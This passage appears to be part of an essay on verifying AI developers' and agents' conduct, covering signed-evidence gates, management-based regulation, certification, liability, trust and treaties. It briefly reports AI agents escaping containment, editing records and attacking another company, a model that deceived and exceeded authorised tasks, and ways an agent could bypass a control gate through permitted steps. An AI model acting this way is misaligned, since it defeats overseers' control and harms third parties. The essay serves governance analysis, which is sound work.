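In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes requiring evidence before an agent does anything with serious consequences, without monitoring its reasoning. Hospitals already treat doctors this way. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence, a patient record and a check for dangerous interactions.

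Suppose an agent has written software to release to customers. It doesn't hold the passwords needed to release it, so it sends a request to a control program, which replies with a random reference number and a list of the evidence required. The agent then goes to three independent services. One confirms that the software passed its tests, another that at least two people approved it, and the third that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each service signs its answer together with the reference number and an expiry time. The control program checks the signatures, the number and the times, applies a fixed rule, and refuses the release if anything is missing. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

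The agent can't forge the evidence, because it doesn't have the services' signing keys, and it can't reuse last week's approval, because the reference number would be wrong. That would be an improvement on records that agents can edit, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. But the protection covers only actions that have to pass through the control program. OpenAI's agents had escaped from the environment meant to contain them, and an agent that finds another way to get the same result can act without the program's permission.

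Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept and acknowledges its limits. A signature shows that a service made a statement, not that the statement is true, so a careless or hacked testing service would let bad software through. The rule may also be badly written, and an agent can pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends that people review unusual patterns of requests, which again requires the human judgement that the signatures were meant to make less necessary.

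## Can standards, required procedures and liability do the work instead?

Most rules that protect the public work without anyone verifying the result. For example, the government requires meat plants to identify where contamination could happen and control it, rather than testing every hamburger for bacteria. Courts can also make a plant pay if its customers fall ill. Defenders of procedure argue that governments should treat AI the same way. If nobody can show that a model has no hidden objective, a regulator who insists on proof has to ban every model or drop the demand. Regulators could start now by instead requiring developers to search for hidden objectives, report honestly what they find and pay for any harm. This would also leave the search to the people who know the model best.

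### Requiring firms to plan

A regulator can require a firm to take a specific step, such as fitting a certain filter to its chimney, or limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe another option, which is to require by law that the firm identify its own risks, write procedures to control them and check that the procedures work. They argue that this suits problems where results are hard to measure and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical rule to fit them all.

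Frontier AI fits that description well. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out that a leash works only while someone holds it, unlike a guardrail, which protects drivers without anyone's attention. They want AI developers to hold the leash by documenting what a system is for, listing the ways it could fail, testing for those failures and monitoring the system after release. They give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. They suggest the company might have done more testing at night if an outsider had reviewed its safety plan.

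American food rules show what such a plan contains. Under a system called HACCP, a food plant lists the hazards at each stage of production and picks the points where it can control them, such as cooking. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how often to check that the limit is met. It also writes down what staff will do if a batch fails a check, and keeps records that inspectors can read.

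Whether a firm does this willingly depends on who benefits. Suppose a study of how thieves could steal a developer's model weights costs $2 million, and the developer expects the study's recommendations to save it $1 million. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the developer won't commission the study unless the expected penalty for not commissioning it is more than $1 million. Suppose the study then recommends a $30 million upgrade that would save the developer only $10 million, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. The developer will skip the upgrade unless it expects a penalty of more than $20 million for skipping it.

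Requiring a firm to study a problem is enough if the fix pays for itself. Massachusetts makes heavy users of toxic chemicals plan how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often need a push both to plan and to carry out the plan, though they say only that this is probable. But a firm that must fix whatever a study finds has a reason to commission a weak study. Coglianese and Lazer warn that food plants may leave a hazard out of their plans if it would be expensive to fix and inspectors are unlikely to spot it.

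Regulators therefore have to judge both the plan and the practice, and American food regulators struggled with both. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line the agency had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed a plan, not whether the plan was any good.

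Planning rules can do some good even when enforcement is imperfect. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic pollution in states with planning laws, and less foodborne illness after HACCP was introduced. But they warn that firms without oversight may "go through the motions", and conclude that some form of auditing is necessary. So even these advocates of management-based regulation don't offer it as a substitute for evidence of conduct.

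An AI regulator would have an advantage over a food regulator because there are so few frontier developers. It could read every plan before approving it, as Canada did for fish processors and the United States did not. Finding reviewers who can tell a good plan from a bad one would be harder.

She would also have to decide how detailed the planning rules should be. Massachusetts requires firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, but that standard is hard to enforce. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating instructions must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Compliance with a list is easier to check, but every added detail removes some of the flexibility that justified using planning rules. California's SB 53 is closer to the Massachusetts model because it mostly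 requires developers to describe their approach.

### What a certificate certifies

Technical standards can supply detail that a law leaves out. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) follows the US standards agency in defining a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies borrow the authority of such standards when they present benchmarks as a form of governance. A benchmark gives a precise score, but the company selling the model may have designed the test, without wider agreement that it measures safety.

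ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, did go through that process, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, not the AI systems themselves. To get a certificate, an organisation needs an AI policy and has to assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose safeguards, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks whether it meets these requirements within a scope that the organisation has defined. A developer's certificate might therefore cover its commercial products but not its unreleased research models. Even within its scope, the certificate shows only that the company has a system for dealing with risks, not that the risks are low.

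The EU's AI Act gives some standards legal force. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO certificate doesn't automatically give a company this presumption.

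Under the presumption, a company only has to prove that it followed the method, not that the method is adequate. An authority can still rebut the presumption by showing that the system breaks the law. But in most cases the committee that wrote the standard judges whether the method makes systems safe, and industry experts often sit on such committees.

### The chemical industry's experiment

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the programme did not require outside checks.

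King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size, in its part of the industry, would normally emit.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. In some models members did significantly worse than non-members, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Members may have looked dirtier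 at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since the programme began. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme contributed little to it. The programme may have done more for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry began regulating itself.

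In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar design for 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Neither result proves that certification had no effect, particularly for accidents, which are rare enough that a study could easily miss a small improvement.

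However, there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Under the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*, the outside auditor checks whether the company's management system meets the specification, not what its plants emit. Only the headquarters and a fraction of a company's plants need certification, according to *Responsible Care*, a page by SRI Quality System Registrar, one of the approved auditors. As the law caught up with the programme, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, the trade magazine Quality Digest reported. Certifiers were therefore largely confirming that companies had procedures the law already required. In Gujarat's reformed audits, by contrast, auditors measured pollution and reported it to a regulator who could punish it.

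Responsible Care may have prevented accidents even before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that joining reduced members' accidents. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and hurts its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers probably need little supervision to prevent failures that annoy their customers, and much more to prevent a model from helping someone attack a third party.

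King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher judged highly successful. A government regulator with the power to shut down plants backed that body. The body twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

### Certified software in aircraft

Aviation offers a better example of safety through procedure. Regulators can't learn much about a new airliner's software by waiting to see whether the plane crashes, so they require evidence of how the manufacturer developed the software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the main standard, DO-178C, which sets five levels of rigour depending on how bad a failure would be.

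At the strictest level, the manufacturer has to link every requirement for the aircraft's system to more detailed software requirements, then to the code that carries them out and the tests that check it. Suppose one requirement is to warn the crew if the plane descends below a certain height with its wheels up. An assessor can trace that requirement to particular lines of code and a particular test. She can also start from any line of code and look for the requirement it serves. If there isn't one, the manufacturer has a problem even if the code works perfectly. Someone other than the author has to be able to review the evidence, and the evidence has to demonstrate the property in question.

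Airliners' safety record suggests that this works, although pilot training, maintenance and backup equipment also deserve credit. But the method depends on the requirements being right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings. The software largely met its requirements, but they rested on mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react.

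A neural network's behaviour comes from its training, and no set of weights corresponds to the requirement about the wheels. An assessor therefore can't trace a requirement to the part of the model that fulfils it, or find a part that serves no requirement, such as a hidden objective, and ask the developer to remove it. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

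ED-324, the European standard under development for AI in aviation, relies on defined operating conditions, records of the data and model, and statistical limits on performance. That could work for a system that recognises runways, because engineers can specify what a runway looks like and the weather in which the system will operate. Defining those conditions is much harder for a general-purpose model, which people use for anything they can think of. Showing that a model meets a statistical limit on rare failures would also take millions of tests.

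Aviation's approach to changes would transfer to AI more easily. Under a companion standard, a software tool used in certification must be requalified after a change, at least for the parts the change affects. If only the environment it runs in changes, the manufacturer has to show that the new environment is equivalent. An AI rule could likewise make old test results lapse after an update unless the developer shows why they still apply. Google would then have had to show why its existing evaluations covered the new Deep Think release, instead of just telling the Midas Project that they did.

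### Punishing false promises

Stated policy can have legal force even if no law required a company to adopt it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose public statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, so good intentions are not a defense.

The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In a case like this, the regulator can ask the company for the tests behind its claim instead of testing the AI system itself. If the company has none, that is evidence that the claim lacked a reasonable basis. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic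 risk could work in a similar way.

Breaking a promise can be expensive for a company. Facebook settled an FTC case over its privacy promises in 2012 and accepted an order restricting its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. But the FTC opened the second investigation only after a whistleblower told newspapers that a political consultancy had harvested users' data. Although Facebook's promise had been public for years, punishing the company required evidence from an insider.

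Deception law, like public scoring, is hardest on companies that make precise promises. Governments can counter this by requiring developers to make specific statements, which combines a duty to disclose with a penalty for lying.

### Paying for the harm

A developer that has to pay for all the harm its models cause has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no regulator has thought of. Nobody has to inspect anything in advance. Under negligence law, the victim must prove that the developer took too little care. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the victim must still prove that the developer's model caused the harm.

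Liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a $200 million precaution that removed the danger would be worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. A developer that cares only about money will skip the precaution, even if a court would certainly find it liable.

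Compulsory insurance helps with this problem when losses are smaller, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's precautions before setting the premium. The US Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using insurers' engineers as outside auditors of chemical plants. But an insurer won't cover a trillion-dollar loss either, and no payment can compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

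Liability also gives developers less reason to prevent harms that nobody can trace. Coglianese and Lazer note that food plants have too little incentive to prevent contamination partly because victims can seldom tell which plant made them ill. A person who loses her savings to a convincing fake email probably can't find out which model wrote it either. If only one victim in ten can identify the developer, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts could multiply the damages by ten, but they would have to know how many victims had gone uncompensated.

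Some legal systems make proof easier for victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a developer can no longer win simply by withholding its records. The victim still has to show that she suffered harm the directive covers.

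### One rule written four ways

The rule "keep model weights secure" can take any of these forms, and each one requires somebody to prove something different.

| Form | What the developer must do | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Prevent anyone from stealing the weights | To punish the developer, that a theft happened; to certify compliance, that none did |
| Procedure | Keep and follow a security plan, and hire a team to attempt a theft every year | That the plan covers the likely attackers, staff followed it and the attempted theft was serious |
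| Disclosure | Publish an accurate summary of its security and report any theft | That the summary was misleading, or that the developer knew of a theft and didn't report it |
| Liability | Pay for any harm that people do with stolen weights | That the weights came from this developer and their use caused the harm; under negligence law, also that security was inadequate |

If a developer has terrible security but no one has tried to steal its weights, it has broken only the procedural rule, or the disclosure rule if it lied. A developer with excellent security still breaks the rule about results if a foreign intelligence service steals its weights, and it may owe damages under strict liability, even though an inspector would have found nothing wrong with its procedures.

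It is hard to prove whether a model's weights have been stolen, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and the developer may never notice. Inspectors can check security procedures before any theft, but they still have to judge whether the attackers hired to test the security were as good as real ones. Publishing the details would help thieves. The developer could instead give them to a regulator in confidence, but the public would then have to rely on the regulator to check them.

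Liability puts the heaviest burden on the victim. Someone may have altered the stolen model so that it no longer matches the original, and the thief may be beyond the reach of any court. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have been just as successful with a model that anyone can download for free.

### Evidence about something else, or at another time

All four versions still need evidence, but changing which evidence is needed, or who must produce it, can be a real improvement. An inspector can confirm that a developer spent three months looking for hidden objectives, even though she can't confirm that there are none. A court can order a company to hand over emails that no outside researcher would see. The law can also require the developer to prove that it took care, rather than leaving the regulator to prove that it didn't.

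The remaining question is whether following the procedures makes people safer. Food regulators can find out whether their procedures work because foodborne illness is common enough to measure, and aviation authorities learn from crashes and near misses. AI developers will get similar feedback about common failures, such as biased hiring tools or wrong answers, but hardly any about whether their procedures prevent a model from helping to cause a pandemic, until one of those procedures fails. For dangers like that, a means–ends gap could go unnoticed, with developers faithfully following procedures that don't make anyone safer.

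It is acceptable to wait for evidence until after harm has occurred if the victims can recover and the developer can pay. Procedural rules can also help the courts, since the records they require developers to keep for inspectors may later show whether a developer was careless. But a developer that expects opposing lawyers to read its risk assessments has a reason to write bland ones. Environmental regulators faced this problem when companies feared that their own audits would become evidence against them, so the regulators assured them that this would generally not happen. An AI regulator that gave the same assurance might get franker records from developers, but would find it harder to punish them.

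## Can trust in institutions and good intentions do the work instead?

A regulator who relies on procedural rules or lawsuits still has to obtain evidence. A more radical reply is that governments could manage with less evidence, because people already rely on strangers without checking on them; hardly anyone, for example, tests tap water before drinking it.

### When checking damages the work

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill (2002) makes the best-known philosophical case against constant checking. When British governments tried to make public services more accountable, she writes, officials chose performance indicators that were easy to measure, and the services responded to them. Schools had a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest exams. Hospitals could shorten their waiting lists fastest by concentrating on certain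 procedures, even if other patients needed treatment more. Police had to prepare cases so thoroughly that they brought fewer criminals to court.

The same could happen in AI. If a regulator ranks developers by the number of safety tests they publish, developers will run a lot of easy tests. An engineer who spends her week documenting those tests has less time to look for a failure that nobody has thought of. O'Neill also warns that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth.

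She wants well-placed trust, not blind trust. People can place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source. Her alternative to league tables is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions have some freedom to govern themselves and account for their work to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. She thinks deception is the main threat to trust, and that secrecy is often harmless.

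A former inspector of public services defended the culture of accountability against her criticism in BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002). She argues that the new accountability has failed by its own standard, because people reported more mistrust as it spread, but she also argues that such reports are poor evidence that people really trust less. If so, they are also poor evidence that accountability has failed. And in Gujarat, stricter checks on auditors reduced pollution.

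O'Neill's examples don't transfer neatly to AI companies either. Most teachers and nurses would try to teach and heal even without inspectors. Many AI engineers would try to build safe models too, but they work for companies that want to launch before their rivals. People who distrust their tap water can buy bottled water, but O'Neill accepts that nobody can opt out of public harms. Someone who distrusts an AI developer can avoid its chatbot, but can't avoid a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with it.

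Her argument therefore works best against certificates and test counts, much like Power's criticism of audit rituals. It does not count against embedded assessment, which is close to her own proposal.

### Who checks the checkers?

O'Neill also raises the old question of who guards the guardians, which she thinks has no complete answer. Auditors check accounts, but somebody then has to trust the auditors. Likewise, trusting a signed record from a chip means trusting the chip's maker, and trusting a verdict means trusting the court.

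Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

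Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit a client. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that supervisors who work inside banks have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. That is a good reason to add penalties, but it has little bearing on whether METR's findings are true.

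Computer scientists have faced a version of this regress. Ken Thompson described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions. A rigged compiler can insert a back door into the programs it translates. It can also pass this ability on to every new version of itself, even when the new version's readable code is clean. Users can't detect the tampering by reading the code, so they seem to have no choice but to trust whoever made the compiler.

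David A. Wheeler later developed a check called diverse double-compiling. The checker translates the suspect compiler's readable code with a second compiler from an unrelated maker. She uses the resulting program to translate the same code again, then compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the two match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its readable code doesn't account for, unless the second compiler carries the same back door. She still has to trust that two unrelated makers didn't both plant it, but that is much easier than trusting one maker.

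Adding auditors helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a violation. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. But if all three rely on the same logs, and there is a 10% chance that someone has doctored the logs well enough to fool anyone, the chance that all three miss it can't fall below 10%. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, which will help most if they and METR don't all depend on the same documents and staff.

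The regress shows that nobody can get a guarantee, but it doesn't make believing a developer as reasonable as believing three separate organisations that tried to prove the developer wrong.

### Motives and the next situation

Evidence of conduct is about the past, but regulators mostly want to know what a developer will do next. Suppose a company has kept every promise for five years. Its managers may care about safety, or they may care only about a reputation worth $5 billion. If breaking a promise would never have earned the company more than $1 billion, it would have kept them all in either case. When breaking one would earn $20 billion, only managers who care about safety will keep it. To predict what the company will do then, regulators need to know why it kept its earlier promises.

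In the discussion below StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader didn't expect Anthropic's Amodei to fake a pause now, because that would throw away trust for very minor gains, but made an exception for an "endgame" in the last few months before superintelligence. In game theory, cooperation based on future dealings can collapse when the players know that the last round is near. Similarly, an AI model's record predicts what the model will do in a new situation only if whatever made it behave well before still operates there.

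Intentions matter as evidence about the future, but psychologists have found that intentions can be surprisingly poor predictors of behaviour. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to give a short talk in another building, some on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The students' reasons for being religious didn't predict who would stop.

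The percentages are rough because the study included so few students. But the finding is worrying for an industry whose companies are racing each other, because sincere people in a hurry may act much like insincere ones. A regulator might learn more by asking whether the people who can stop a launch would lose a bonus for doing so, which is also easier to check than a chief executive's motives.

### Do states keep their treaties?

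Governments have long made treaties that nobody can force them to keep. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) take it as a working assumption that states generally comply with their treaties, because they think nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They mostly blame violations on ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time it takes to make changes. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and continued discussion work better than punishment.

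Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it. But they object that states choose which treaties to write, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose a country's emissions are going to fall by 10% because its old power stations are closing. If it signs a treaty requiring a 9% cut, it will comply perfectly, but nobody will learn whether it would have kept a promise to cut them by 40%. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom think a treaty that demands a larger change creates a greater temptation to cheat, and so needs stronger enforcement.

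Enforcement needn't be written into a treaty. Dai, a political scientist, cites evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union kept some arms control agreements partly because each expected to be punished for a dramatic breach.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies' promises. When a company kept its promise to the White House to describe what its models can do, it was also advertising them, so this is little evidence that it would keep a promise that went against its interests.

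### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is a hard test for both sides. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no body to carry out inspections. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has routine and special inspections, as Dai points out. A state that suspected a breach of the biological treaty could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

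The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but without inspections they couldn't prove it. The programme became widely known only after senior scientists defected, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

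The explanations that Chayes and Chayes favour don't fit this breach. Officials who thought their programme was legal would have had less reason to invent a story about meat, even though the convention leaves some room for argument by permitting work on dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes. And a state that could run a programme this large also had the capacity to close it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain the case better. Most members had never wanted biological weapons, so they gave up nothing by complying, and the United States had renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union had to give up a great deal to comply and had little reason to fear getting caught if it didn't.

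One case can't settle a dispute about treaties in general. It also doesn't show that inspectors would have succeeded, since vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment.

The lack of verification also hurt the United States, which had kept its promise for two decades but couldn't convince the Soviet Union that it had. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly running a programme of their own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites as part of an exchange of inspections.

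### Human control of military AI

The statements that followed the November 2026 meeting between presidents Trump and Xi are weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

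"Involved" and "under control" could mean different things. An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but can hardly be controlling it. A rival can't tell from a missile's flight whether anyone approved the launch, and checking would require access to military computers that no army is likely to grant.

Chayes and Chayes would probably recommend defining the terms and continuing to talk. The two governments made talking easier in September by agreeing on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Downs and his co-authors would ask what either army has given up, and so far neither has announced giving up anything. The statements could still be useful if both governments already want to avoid a war that a machine starts by mistake. But then their restraint would come mostly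 from self-interest, and it might end if one side came to believe that faster weapons would win.

### Signals that are hard to fake

A party that can't prove its good intentions can sometimes give evidence of them by doing something a party with bad intentions would be unlikely to copy. Economists call this a costly signal. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a degree can show employers that someone is able even if the course taught nothing, because less able people find it harder to finish.

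A signal of good intentions works only if sending it costs an honest party less than being believed is worth, and would cost a dishonest party more. Suppose being believed is worth $500 million to a developer, through easier recruitment and friendlier regulators. A six-week delay costs a careful developer $300 million, because it wanted some of that time to fix its security anyway, and would cost a careless one $800 million. Only the careful developer delays, so observers can tell the two apart. If being believed were worth $1 billion, both would delay and observers would learn nothing from it.

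AI companies have tried both kinds of signal that the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it pays for something up front, such as moving troops to a border. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish it for abandoning.

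Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

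Outsiders can confirm the announcement but not the original schedule. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. The delay may also have cost Anthropic little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research also continues during the delay. Lifland's estimate measures the benefit to the public, and a late product could still cost the company a lot of revenue. But investors didn't seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The shares had been volatile, so one morning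 proves little, but if a delay did raise the share price, even a careless company would be glad to copy it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careful, and that a careful company would announce such a delay 60% of the time. The announcement raises her estimate to only 60% if a careless company would do the same 40% of the time, but to 91% if a careless company would do so just 6% of the time. Evaluators inside Anthropic could help her decide between 40% and 6% by checking planning documents from before the decision and records of what the company's computers did in November and December.

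Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. A company's choice not to send a signal is also evidence. Karpf notes that Amodei's worries were not enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

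Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release the model and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but they haven't seen the test results that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

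OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own model, so its explanation is more credible than a boast would be. But a developer that cared only about money might also have shelved the model, especially with a better version a few weeks away. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of its intentions. It announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Almost any company would stop to find out how that happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the earlier slowdowns that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to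 slow down.

**Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust** elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The trust is an attempt to constrain the company, because directors whom shareholders didn't choose could put safety ahead of profit. Outsiders can confirm more about the trust than about the delay or the shelved model, because Anthropic described the trust's powers in its filing to go public, where lying to investors is illegal.

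They can't confirm that the trustees would use those powers against the managers when billions of dollars were at stake. The arrangement also benefits Anthropic's founders in other ways, by appealing to recruits and helping to keep public shareholders from interfering. Fortune reported that a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which the trust's directors overruled the managers on an expensive decision, recorded in minutes that an outside evaluator could read.

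### Trust before and after checking

If Anthropic says it delayed a training run, someone might believe it because Amodei has worried about AI risk for ten years. This trust is a substitute for evidence, since it would be just as strong if the delay were fake. Someone else might believe it because evaluators compared the old schedule with the computing records. She may then believe Anthropic's next statement about its schedule before anyone has checked it, but her trust is based on evidence from the earlier check.

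Trust of the second kind saves a great deal of work. If an inspector picks 60 of a developer's many hundred claims at random and finds all 60 true, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the claims are false, without checking the rest. O'Neill's well-placed trust is of this kind, and so is most people's trust in tap water, because laboratories test it.

But the inspector's result covers only the kinds of claim she was able to check, and a dishonest developer may lie only about the claim that matters most. She should check the most important claims directly and sample the others. Her trust should also lapse when the company's owners, managers or incentives change, because the company built its record under the old ones. And sixty accurate statements about schedules and security give her little reason to believe a developer that says its model has no hidden objective, because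 even an honest developer may not know whether the model has one.

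## What should regulators do when the evidence cannot be had?

A regulator may have to decide whether a model can be sold when nobody, including its developer, knows if it has a hidden objective. Waiting for proof is also a decision, because the model is either on sale or off the market in the meantime.

Demands for evidence can push a regulator to act or to wait, since people use the word for two things. Evidence of compliance shows that a developer kept a rule, while evidence of harm shows that the public needed the rule. The case for verification concerns only compliance. An inspector could check whether developers register their large training runs even if no unregistered run has ever hurt anyone.

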